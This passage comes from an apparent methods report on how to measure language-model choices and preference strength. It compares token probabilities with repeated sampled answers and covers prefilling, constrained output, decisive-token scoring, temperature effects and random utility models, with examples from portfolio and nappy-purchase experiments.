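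The choice of floor could matter more in a study of preferences. Suppose A has nearly all the probability and B is missing from the list. B's letter share is about 0.01% with a floor of −9 and 0.00003% with a floor of −15, a negligible difference. The log odds of A over B, however, rise from 9 to 15. Buchanan and Foster use log odds to measure how strongly a model prefers an option, which is safe for open-weight models because the researchers have every logit. With a truncated list, the researcher's arbitrary floor would determine the measured strength of the strongest preferences.

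If the model begins with an opening phrase, both letters can be missing from the returned token probabilities. Assigning them the same floor probability then gives each letter a 50% share, which looks like indifference but contains no information about the options.

### Stricter instructions and prefilled replies

The simplest fix is to tell the model to write only a letter. Wang and colleagues found that stricter wording usually reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. It also changes the question. A model can answer "Which do you prefer?" with "neither" or "it depends", but "Reply with A or B only" rules out those answers.

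Buchanan and Foster tried three wordings of their portfolio question. Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 stayed at 1.000 throughout, but the index varied in the other models:

| Model | "reply with A or B only" | "Reply with only A or B", compact layout | "Your answer must be exactly A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.9995 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.964 | 0.925 |
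| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.670 |

The strictest wording gave the lowest index for Llama 3.1 70B and Ministral, but this version also changed "Option A" to "Portfolio A", so the result doesn't show that strictness lowers the index. If the reply still began with "I choose Option", the mismatch between the two nouns may have shifted probability away from the letters. Whatever the cause, prompts that ask for the same thing can differ by nine points in completeness.

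In a *prefilled* reply, the researcher writes the first words and the model continues from them. Buchanan and Foster prefilled "I choose Option" for open-weight models. For closed models, they could only add those words to the end of the user's message, so the model's reply could still begin with any words.

Prefilling the reply with "I choose Option" removes opening phrases such as "Sure" and makes refusal awkward, because the model would have to abandon a sentence in which it has apparently agreed to choose. The measured probability of each letter is therefore conditional on that opening. If the model would seldom write those words itself, the probability may still be worth knowing, but it is not an estimate of what users would see.

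Prefilling doesn't always achieve its purpose, as the 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B shows. In the comparison by Ahnert and colleagues, prefilling "My answer is" also barely improved stability in the largest models and made the smallest less stable.

A prefilled reply also prevents the model from reasoning before it chooses, and reasoning can change the choice. Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values a portfolio at

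$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. When they told four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimate of $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral 3 8B. It rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.0031 to 0.0039 for Qwen 3 8B.

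These changes are large enough to reverse choices. With the first estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, the formula scores a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation above one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation (3.9 against 0.9). With the estimate after reasoning, the riskier portfolio scores higher (5.0 against 4.4). Buchanan and Foster therefore say they measure the default preference a model has before it reasons. I would hesitate to treat that default as the preference of a model that normally reasons first.

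### Scoring the full option text

Researchers can avoid letters altogether by scoring each option's full text, as cloze scoring does. For an option made of tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$ and a prompt $x$, the score is

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

This no longer requires the model to match letters to options, and it removes any bias toward particular letters. But the wording of the options now affects the result.

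Each additional token multiplies an option's probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer options tend to score lower. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token option such as "shut down" scores 0.25 and an eight-token description of continuing to run scores about 0.004, even if the model does not prefer shutdown.

The usual correction for length divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this can overcorrect. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.30, and another is a four-token name or fixed phrase whose first token has a probability of 0.10 and whose other tokens are then certain. The model would write the single-token option three times as often, but the correction ranks the four-token option higher because its per-token average is $0.10^{1/4} \approx 0.56$.

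Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. Suppose a model completes a question about its future with "keep running" 15% of the time, "continue operating" 10%, "stay on" 10% and "shut down" 20%. If the researcher compares only "continue operating" and "shut down", shutdown is twice as probable, although the three wordings for continuing total 35%. Qian and colleagues tested a correction for how common a phrase is in general, but it doesn't add back the probability of the synonyms.

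In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) scores a set of fixed answer phrases, or anchors, for World Values Survey questions. Johnson then normalises the scores, averages them over paraphrases of the question, and makes a Bayesian adjustment for bias towards particular anchors. Averaging over paraphrases reduces the influence of the question's wording, but each anchor is still only one of many ways to express an answer.

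Full-text scoring also changes the task, because the cloze format doesn't list the options for the model to choose between. If the prompt does list them with letters, the model can answer with just "B", so some of the probability goes to the letter instead of the option's text.

### Constrained output

A researcher who controls the decoding can block every token that would lead to an answer outside the offered options. The software sets the probability of those tokens to zero and rescales the rest. This guarantees a valid answer and is the only way to reach a completeness index of exactly 1 at a temperature above zero.

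When the answer is a single letter, however, rescaling is the same calculation that produces the letter share. In the worked example, constrained sampling would give A 80% of the time, even though free replies choose B more often than A. Drawing a hundred constrained samples only estimates a number that the researcher could have calculated from the first token. The model also cannot refuse unless the menu includes a refusal. Valid answers are not necessarily reliable, since this constraint made the smallest models in the study by Ahnert and colleagues less stable.

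Constraining longer answers to a fixed list can produce answers the model would almost never write freely. Suppose the permitted answers are "Yes" and "No comment", and the model's first token is "No" with probability 0.6 and "Yes" with probability 0.4. In free replies, "comment" follows "No" only 1% of the time, because the model usually answers with a plain no. Full-text scoring therefore gives "No comment" a probability of 0.006. Under the constraint, only "comment" can follow "No", so the recorded answer is "No comment" 60% of the time.

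*Structured output* applies the same idea to a whole format, such as a form with a field named "choice". The software forces the field name and punctuation, and the model then fills in a permitted value. As with a prefilled reply, the choice depends on text the model may not have written by itself. The order of the fields also matters, because the model writes an explanation before choosing if a "reason" field comes first, but explains a choice it has already made if that field comes second.

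Training can have nearly the same effect as blocking tokens. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they penalized probability on off-menu tokens, and the completeness index rose from 0.902 to above 0.99. The same training gave the model a risk attitude they had chosen in advance, so its letter probabilities no longer measured the original model's preference.

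## When do token probabilities and repeated answers measure the same thing?

Token probabilities and repeated answers give the same result if the researcher reads the probabilities at the point where each reply commits to an option, averages them over many replies, and samples at temperature 1 without truncation. Sun and Zhang (2025) proved this in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* and showed that reading the probabilities can take far fewer replies than counting answers.

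First-token scoring goes wrong when a model opens with something other than an option letter. Sun and Zhang avoid this by looking for the *decisive token* (they call it the pivot token), the first token in a reply that settles which option the model chooses. In both "I would choose Huggies" and "Based on the information provided, I would choose Huggies", it is the first token of "Huggies", though it comes several tokens later in the second reply.

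### Reading the probabilities

For each reply, the researcher finds the decisive token, looks up the probability of every option at that position, and rescales these probabilities to add up to one:

$$b_A = \frac{p_\tau(A)}{\sum_j p_\tau(j)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the position of the decisive token, $p_\tau(A)$ is the probability of option A at that position, and the sum runs over all the options. This is the same calculation as the letter share, except that the position varies between replies.

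The rescaling removes differences unrelated to the choice. In Sun and Zhang's data, GPT-4o usually followed "I would choose" with asterisks for bold type or with "to buy", and followed it directly with an unformatted "Pampers" in only 151 of 16,000 replies. Judging by the counts, the first token of "Pampers" had a probability of about 1% at that position. This probability is low because of how the model formats and words its replies, not because of its preference between brands.

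In the worked example from the start of this report, half the replies open with a letter, so their first token is the decisive one, and $b_A$ there is 0.80. The other half open with "I" and never choose A, so their $b_A$ is 0. The average is 0.40, which equals A's answer frequency.

### Why the two averages agree

Take all the replies that have the same text before the decisive token. The next token has to be one of the options, so the share of these replies that choose A is $b_A$. If $G$ stands for the earlier text, including the fact that the next token decides, then

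$$\Pr(\text{choice} = A \mid G) = b_A$$

The law of total expectation states that the average of a conditional probability, taken over everything it depends on, is the overall probability. Averaging both sides over the texts the model might write therefore gives

$$E[b_A] = E[\Pr(\text{choice} = A \mid G)] = \Pr(\text{choice} = A) = F_A$$

where $F_A$ is the answer frequency of A over unlimited replies. The proof works for any mixture of openings, short or long. It does require the model to draw each token according to its original probabilities, which means a temperature of 1 and no top-p truncation.

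### Why probabilities need fewer replies

Chance affects both the text before the token that decides the answer and the choice of that token. Counting repeated answers includes both sources of variation, while reading the token's probabilities removes the variation from choosing it.

Let $Y$ be 1 if a reply chooses A and 0 otherwise. The law of total variance splits the variance of $Y$ into the two parts:

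$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(b_A) + E[b_A(1-b_A)]$$

The last term can't be negative, so the probabilities never vary more than the choices do. In the worked example, the variance is 0.24 for the choices and 0.16 for the probabilities. Since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of replies, a researcher who counts answers needs 1.5 times as many replies for equal precision. The difference is modest because the opening has a large effect on the choice in this example.

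Sun and Zhang extend both results to smooth functions of the choice shares, such as how strongly demand responds to price. As the number of replies grows, estimates from probabilities and from counts converge to the same value, and those from probabilities converge at least as fast.

### The nappy experiment

Sun and Zhang tested the method by asking GPT-4o whether to buy Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. They fixed the price of Huggies at 30 cents per nappy and varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. At each of the 16 prices, they collected 1,000 replies at temperature 1 and requested the 20 most probable tokens at every position.

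The decisive token came at position 6.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so scoring only the first token would not have worked. Token probabilities and repeated answers gave almost identical shares for Pampers at every price. GPT-4o nearly always chose Pampers when it was cheaper than Huggies, and about half the time when it cost 34 cents.

The sample variance, averaged over the 16 prices, was 0.0046 for the probabilities and 0.1109 for the choices. Counting choices would therefore take about 24 times as many replies to reach the same precision. A standard error of two percentage points would require about 12 replies per price using probabilities and 280 using counted choices.

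They also imply that only about 4% of the variation in GPT-4o's choices came from the text before the decisive token. The model's openings were short and mostly neutral, which is close to the best case for the method. Longer or more varied openings would probably reduce the saving.

The researchers then estimated price sensitivity with a random utility model. Using all the choices at 13 of the prices, they got a coefficient of −0.463, meaning that each extra cent lowered the estimated value of a brand by 0.463 units. With a single reply per price, the average estimate was −0.468 from probabilities and −8.754 from choices. When there is only one choice per price, the language model often seems to switch brands abruptly, which looks like extreme sensitivity to price.

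| Target for the price coefficient, reached 95% of the time | Replies per price, probabilities | Replies per price, choices |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the full-sample value | 5 | 93 |
| Within 5% of the full-sample value | 16 | 383 |

The probabilities lost this advantage with 100 replies per price, when the choices in those replies predicted GPT-4o's behaviour at the three remaining prices slightly better (a mean absolute error of 0.044, compared with 0.046 for the probabilities).

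Standard statistical software also doesn't show the gain in precision from using probabilities. At 100 replies per price, it reported the same standard error, 0.026, for estimates from choices and estimates from probabilities. But when Sun and Zhang repeatedly redrew the data, the estimates from choices had a standard deviation of 0.022, and those from probabilities only 0.005. A researcher who uses probabilities should therefore measure the uncertainty by resampling, because the default formula overstates it about fivefold.

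Sun and Zhang suggest that the method could help find rare choices. An option with a probability of 0.1% at the decisive token has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 replies, but a researcher can read its probability from the first reply if the interface returns it. If the model makes the rare choice only after an unusual opening, however, the researcher still has to sample that opening.

### Other temperatures

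Temperature can bias the probabilities even if the researcher reads them before it changes them. It also affects the text that comes before the decisive token, and so changes which probabilities the researcher reads.

Suppose a model opens with "I" 70% of the time and "Based on" 30% of the time. It then chooses A with probability 0.6 after "I" and 0.2 after "Based on". For simplicity, suppose each opening is a single random choice.

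| Temperature | Average probability of A at the decisive token | Answer frequency of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 59% |
| Approaching 0 | 60% | 100% |

At temperature 0.5, the model opens with "I" 84% of the time, so the average probability of A rises even though the model's original probabilities are the same. How often the model answers A rises further, because the lower temperature also affects the decisive token. A is now ahead on both measures, whereas B was ahead at temperature 1.

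Sun and Zhang varied the temperature with Pampers priced at 31 cents. At temperatures below 1, the sampled choices overstated the share of Pampers, the more popular brand, while the token probabilities stayed close to its share at temperature 1. The bias in the probabilities was presumably small because how GPT-4o began its answer had little effect on which brand it chose. At temperatures above 1, both measures moved towards an even split, the choices more than the probabilities. Above 1.8, the model wrote nonsense.

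Temperature probably explains some of the disagreement between token probabilities and sampled answers in Nutter and colleagues' study of beliefs about invented things. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which would lower a probability of 13.7% to about 9%. But their sampled figure for the grafted Llama model and famous fiction was 2.0%, so temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

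### Replies that don't fit the method

A reply has no decisive token if the model refuses or reaches the length limit before deciding. The researcher can treat these replies as a separate outcome and give every option a probability of 0 in them. If 10 of 100 replies are refusals and the average probability of A in the others is 0.7, the estimates are 63% for A, 27% for B and 10% for refusal. These still match the answer frequencies, but the refusal rate is an ordinary count, so using token probabilities doesn't make it more precise.

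A model can also change its answer partway through a reply. If a reply begins "I choose A" and ends "on reflection, B is better", the decisive token under Sun and Zhang's definition is the A, but the final answer is B. The average probability of A therefore matches how often the model first chooses A. It can differ from how often A is the final answer by at most the share of replies in which the model changes its answer, so if that share is 3%, the difference is at most three percentage points.

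Software that searches for the first mention of an option can also read token probabilities at the wrong position. In "Pampers is softer, but I would choose Huggies", the first option mentioned is Pampers, but the model chooses Huggies. The proof doesn't cover probabilities from the wrong position, and more samples won't correct them.

Averaging token probabilities instead of counting choices helps least when the text before the answer already settles the choice. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning, which favours A in half of its replies and B in the other half, and then names the favoured option with a probability of 99%. The average probability of A is 50%, which equals the expected share of replies that choose A. But the variance is 0.240 for the probabilities and 0.250 for the choices, so averaging the probabilities takes only 4% fewer replies to reach the same precision. If the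 final probabilities were exactly 0 or 1, it would save no replies.

A single reading is also misleading here, because it shows 99% for an option that the model chooses half the time. Sun and Zhang say their measure captures the model's distribution over the options in a single run. That description fits their nappy experiment, where the openings hardly mattered, but not a model whose reasoning leads to different answers in different runs.

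Reasoning models are harder to measure because a provider may hide the reasoning and the model may consider several options before choosing one. Asking for the decision first makes the decisive token easier to find, but Sun and Zhang note that this may miss important turning points in the reasoning.

### Which models still return token probabilities

Developers of closed models have made token probabilities harder to get, and as of late 2026 several leading models do not return them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) surveys access to token probabilities for models released up to March 2026, and the companies' documentation covers some of the newer ones.

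| Models | Token probabilities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 20 most probable tokens | Hsiao |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 5 most probable tokens, depending on settings | Hsiao |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 most probable tokens | Hsiao |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Hsiao |
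| Claude models | None | Hsiao |

The entries for GPT-6 come from OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings and any requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting. An earlier edition of the guide lists "none" among the settings for GPT-5.6, too.

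Being able to request token probabilities doesn't guarantee getting the ones needed. A user reports in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the sampled token but an empty list of alternatives. Hsiao obtained alternatives from GPT-5.4, so the result may depend on the interface or the date. The sampled token's probability alone isn't enough for Sun and Zhang's calculation. If "A" has a probability of 0.55, "B" could have 0.45 or 0.05, which would make A's rescaled probability 55% or 92%.

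Another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that log-probabilities came back empty whenever the user required a structured answer.

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. The layer's log-probability field is "always empty", according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* (2025) and a Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性* (2026). The layer also ignores most unsupported fields without an error message (Anthropic, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*), so a script that requests probabilities may run normally and collect none.

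None of this affects open-weight models, and older closed models remain useful for some purposes. In August 2026, OpenAI still listed the version of GPT-4o from the nappy experiment in its interface documentation. But results from these models may not apply to the newest closed ones.

### Working without them

Counting sampled answers can substitute for reading token probabilities. If the model chooses an option half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 replies and about 5 with 400.

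Losing access to token probabilities may reduce precision less than the nappy experiment suggests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason before they answer. If that reasoning usually determines the choice, researchers would need almost as many sampled replies even with the probabilities at the decisive token. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without access to those probabilities.

Researchers can also no longer control sampling for some of these models. The temperature setting is unavailable for GPT-6 Astra. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and a related setting. Answer counts from these models therefore measure their behavior under whatever sampling rule the developer uses. The counts are a reasonable guide to what users see, but outsiders can't confirm that they match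 the model's original probabilities.

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Hsiao had models answer true or false to whether a text met some standard and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao then added a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and a request to argue both sides before deciding. On tests of factual accuracy, these additions reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 9.1% to 3.3%. Calibration error is roughly the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often its answer was true.

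Hsiao also compared stated confidence with scores from token probabilities in four GPT models. In the two GPT-5 models, stated confidence held up better on tasks where human raters tended to disagree. The comparison covered only these four models and three tasks, so the evidence is thin. It also used human ratings as the standard, so it doesn't show that a model stating 70% confidence in an option would choose it in 70 of 100 replies. The same warning and debate changed the confidence scores of all ten models in the factual-accuracy tests, which suggests that stated confidence depends heavily on how the researcher asks for it.

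Researchers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and request token probabilities, but Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that these may not predict what the models choose with reasoning on.

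## Does an answer frequency show how strong a preference is?

When the model, prompt format and temperature are fixed, a more lopsided answer frequency usually goes with a larger difference in value between the options. But researchers can't use these frequencies to compare preference strength across models, because a frequency of 70% can reflect a small difference in one model and a large one in another. Instruction tuning also pushes many frequencies towards 0% or 100%, even on questions where nothing is at stake.

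### Sampling as a random utility model

The argument for reading strength from frequency comes from the random utility model of human choice. Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee every morning, and the value they place on each drink varies randomly from day to day. If they value tea far more on average, they will seldom choose coffee. If they value the two almost equally, they will choose each about half the time.

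Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model's sampling rule has exactly this form. Give each token $i$ the total

$$U_i = u_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

where $u_i$ is its logit, $T$ is the temperature and $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent shock from the standard Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel shock falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. The claim is that the chance of token $i$ having the highest total equals its softmax probability.

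Token $i$ beats token $j$ when $\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + (u_i - u_j)/T$. The shocks are independent, so for a fixed $\varepsilon_i$ the chance of beating every other token is a product:

$$\prod_{j \neq i} \exp\left(-e^{-\varepsilon_i}\, e^{(u_j-u_i)/T}\right)$$

To cover all values of $\varepsilon_i$, weight this product by the Gumbel density, $e^{-\varepsilon_i}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon_i})$, and integrate. The density's second factor is the term that the product lacks for $j = i$, so the exponents add up to $-e^{-\varepsilon_i}K$, where $K = \sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/T}$ now runs over every token. Substituting $t = e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ gives

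$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K} = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

which is the softmax formula. The software doesn't have to draw any shocks for this to hold. Ordinary sampling already makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as a chooser of this kind would.

With two options, the formula can run backwards, from a frequency to a gap between logits:

$$\frac{u_A - u_B}{T} = \ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}$$

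If a model answers A in 70% of replies at temperature 1, and every reply opens with the letter it chooses, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Changing the temperature changes the frequency but leaves the gap alone:

| Temperature | Gap divided by temperature | Frequency of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.24 | 98.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 60.4% |

A logit gap of 0.85 between two answers at temperature 1 and a gap of 0.17 at temperature 0.2 both produce the favored answer 70% of the time. A researcher can therefore calculate the gap from the answer frequency only if they know the temperature.

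Psychologists and statisticians reached similar formulas long before language models existed. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model also adds a random shock to each option, but draws the shocks from a normal distribution. The 1952 Bradley–Terry model, which people use to rank chess players from the results of their games, gives each option a positive score $s$ and sets the chance that A beats B at $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. Setting $s = \exp(u/T)$ turns this into the two-option softmax.

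The choice between these models affects measured strength. Under Bradley–Terry, an option chosen 99% of the time leads by 5.4 times as much as one chosen 70% of the time. Under Thurstone's model with equal, independent shocks, it leads by 4.4 times as much. Researchers have to assume one distribution or the other for human subjects, but not for a language model, since the softmax is part of the program. For an open-weight model, they can also read the logits directly.

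### Do the logits follow the value of the options?

The proof holds for any softmax, whatever the tokens mean. If a model continues "The cat sat on the" with "mat" 70% of the time and "sofa" 30%, the formula gives "mat" a lead of 0.85, but nobody would call that a preference. To interpret a gap between option letters as a difference in value, researchers need evidence that the gap depends on what the options offer.

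Buchanan and Foster looked for this evidence by asking seven open-weight and five closed models their portfolio questions. They built 170 portfolios with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. For each open-weight model, they read the letter logits for 680 pairs in which neither portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation. For the closed models, they used 400 pairs and sampled 20 replies to each version of a question.

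They asked every question twice, with the portfolios swapped between the letters, and took half the difference between the two gaps:

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{swapped}}\right)$$

Suppose A leads B by 1.5 in the first version, and A trails by 0.5 after the swap. The corrected gap is 1.0 in favour of the portfolio that A stood for at first, and the remaining 0.5 is a bonus for the letter or its position. They then fitted the corrected gaps to their value formula, in which $\beta$ measures aversion to risk:

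$$\Delta z = \kappa\,(V_A - V_B), \qquad V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

The *scale* $\kappa$ converts value into logits. One unit of value is worth one percentage point of expected return when the second term of the formula stays the same.

The results support reading the strength of a preference from the size of the gap. Among the open-weight models, the corrected gap averaged 6.1 in size when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, 4.2 when the higher return came with more risk, and 1.8 when the researchers had designed the two portfolios to be about equal in value. When one portfolio was better on both counts, all twelve models gave it the higher probability. The formula also accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' gaps.

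That last figure overstates how well the formula fits, however, because the researchers chose the 680 pairs to estimate $\kappa$ and $\beta$ precisely, which favours pairs with large differences in return and risk. When they drew pairs at random from the same grid, the formula explained only 48% to 71% of the variation, and the estimate of $\kappa$ rose in all seven models, by 7% to 47%. One explanation is that the gap grows more slowly than the difference in value, so a gap twice as large indicates a difference more than twice as large.

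### The same frequency in different models

Choices identify value only up to a scale. Doubling $\kappa$ and halving every difference in value leaves each frequency as it was, so the frequencies alone can't show which of the two is right. Buchanan and Foster settle the matter by measuring value in points of return, and then find that $\kappa$ varies enormously between models. The last two columns below follow from their estimates by arithmetic:

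| Model | Scale $\kappa$ | Frequency of an option worth one point more | Difference in value behind a 70% frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 81% | 0.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 74% | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 65% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 62% | 1.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 60% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 59% | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 58% | 2.7 |
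| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 57% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 56% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 54% | 5.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 52% | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 51% | 22.0 |

If Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B both choose a portfolio 70% of the time, the advantage behind that choice is nearly forty times as large for Llama. The two models therefore don't prefer the portfolio equally strongly, at least if strength means how much return they would give up for it.

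The data can't rule out that Gemma 4's high $\kappa$ reflects a stronger preference for higher returns. In studies of people, economists usually treat a low scale parameter as a sign of noisy choice, but the frequencies alone can't distinguish a weak preference from erratic choice.

An experiment in the same paper makes the second reading more plausible. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same value function, with a nearly neutral attitude to risk, but with target scales of 1, 2 and 4. The estimated scales were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. The three versions would therefore choose an option worth one point more than the alternative 73%, 88% and 98% of the time, respectively. A developer can evidently change how decisive a model's choices are without changing the intended trade-off.

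Within one model, the scale $\kappa$ cancels out of comparisons if it is the same for both questions. A gap of 2 between one pair of options then means twice the difference in value of a gap of 1 between another pair. Buchanan and Foster assume that $\kappa$ is the same, but their checks suggest that this holds only roughly. Rewording the question lowered $\kappa$ from 0.311 to 0.186 in Qwen 3 8B and from 0.039 to 0.020 in Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for reasoning before the choice raised it to 0.608 in Qwen 3 8B and to 0.182 in Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed it in Gemma 2 9B. Answer frequencies from two differently worded questions can therefore differ only because $\kappa$ differs.

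With closed models, researchers can observe only the ratio $\kappa/T$. They can work out $\kappa$ if they set the temperature, but the interfaces of some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have no temperature setting. An outsider then can't tell a steep scale from a low temperature.

A small number of samples also makes it hard to tell strong preferences apart. A gap of 5 gives a frequency of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Twenty replies would be unanimous about 87% of the time with a gap of 5 and almost always with a gap of 10, so a researcher who sees 20 out of 20 has little evidence about which gap produced it. Frequencies are most informative when the options are close in value.

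This suggests that a better measure of strength is how much of something else it takes to make the model indifferent. In the portfolio study, $\beta$ is such a measure. It is the ratio of two slopes, so $\kappa$ and the temperature cancel, and it can be compared between models in a way that answer frequencies cannot. If the standard deviation of a portfolio with a 5% return doubles from 10% to 20%, the fitted formula implies that Qwen 3 14B would need a return of about 6.0% to value the riskier portfolio as highly, and Ministral 3 8B would need about 9.1%.

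In some models, even this exchange rate depends on the wording of the prompt. For Gemma 4, $\beta$ stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three versions of the prompt. For Ministral it fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to giving risk no weight.

### Adding a worse option

If an answer's frequency measured how strongly a model prefers A to B, adding an option that nobody should want would not change the odds between A and B. Within a single prompt, the softmax guarantees a similar property, because the ratio of two probabilities depends only on their two logits. But adding an option changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits and the odds can change.

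Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio worse than both A and B. A score of 1 would mean that the odds stayed the same, and no model reached it. The five closed models scored between 0.301 (GPT-4o) and 0.802 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), within the range of the open-weight models.

These scores don't compare models fairly, because they depend on the scale. The score comes from the change in log odds, and a model with a high $\kappa$ turns a small change in value into a large change in log odds. Dividing by $\kappa$ removes this effect. The conversion below treats each model's average score as if it came from a single comparison, so the figures are approximate:

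| Model | Score | Change in log odds | Change in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Gemma 4 has the worst score but the smallest change in value, while Llama 3.1 8B has the best score and the second-largest change in value. Llama's odds barely move because they barely respond to anything. Raising the temperature has a similar effect. At temperature 2, Gemma 4's score would rise from about 0.12 to about 0.41, even though its logits would not change.

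In the three fine-tuned versions of Llama, the score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496 as the target scale rose from 1 to 4. The change in value divided by the scale still grew from about 0.10 to 0.28 points, so the scale doesn't explain the whole drop.

By either measure, the worse option changes the intensity of a preference more than the order of the options. Suppose it moves the gap between A and B by 2.7 towards B, as it might in Gemma 4. If A led by 6, its share of the A and B choices falls from 99.8% to 96%, which a researcher counting a few dozen replies would hardly notice. If A led by 1, its share falls from 73% to 15% and the apparent preference reverses. Buchanan and Foster likewise conclude that the models' ordering of the portfolios is fairly stable but the intensity of preference is not, and their tests for preference cycles also support this view. When a model favours one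 option by a wide margin, a researcher can therefore put more trust in which option it favours than in the size of the margin.

### Models that give one answer every time

The portfolio results still depend on frequencies changing with the options, however steep the scale. In many tuned models the frequencies hardly change, because the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to pick A with probability 70% and B with 30%. It picked A in all 200 separate calls at temperature 1. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

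A higher temperature doesn't help, as the formula for the gap shows. On some tasks the leading answer's logit was more than 14 above the next answer's. Reducing a gap of 14 to 0.85 takes a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Models also concentrate their answers on one option when they are unlikely to have a preference. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of calls, and from 1 to 100 it chose 42 in 78%. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time. Five other model families also each favoured a particular number. Under the random utility model, choosing one of ten options 97% of the time implies that its value is much higher than the others', but few people would say that GPT-4o strongly values the number 7. A frequency of 97% for an option that matters is therefore weak evidence of a strong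 preference, unless the same model spreads its answers across the options when the choice doesn't matter.

Instruction tuning seems responsible for much of this. Jang and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models on five tasks that specified a distribution. They measured error by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.30 for a model that always answers A on the 70/30 task.

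| Model | Average error, base | Average error, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

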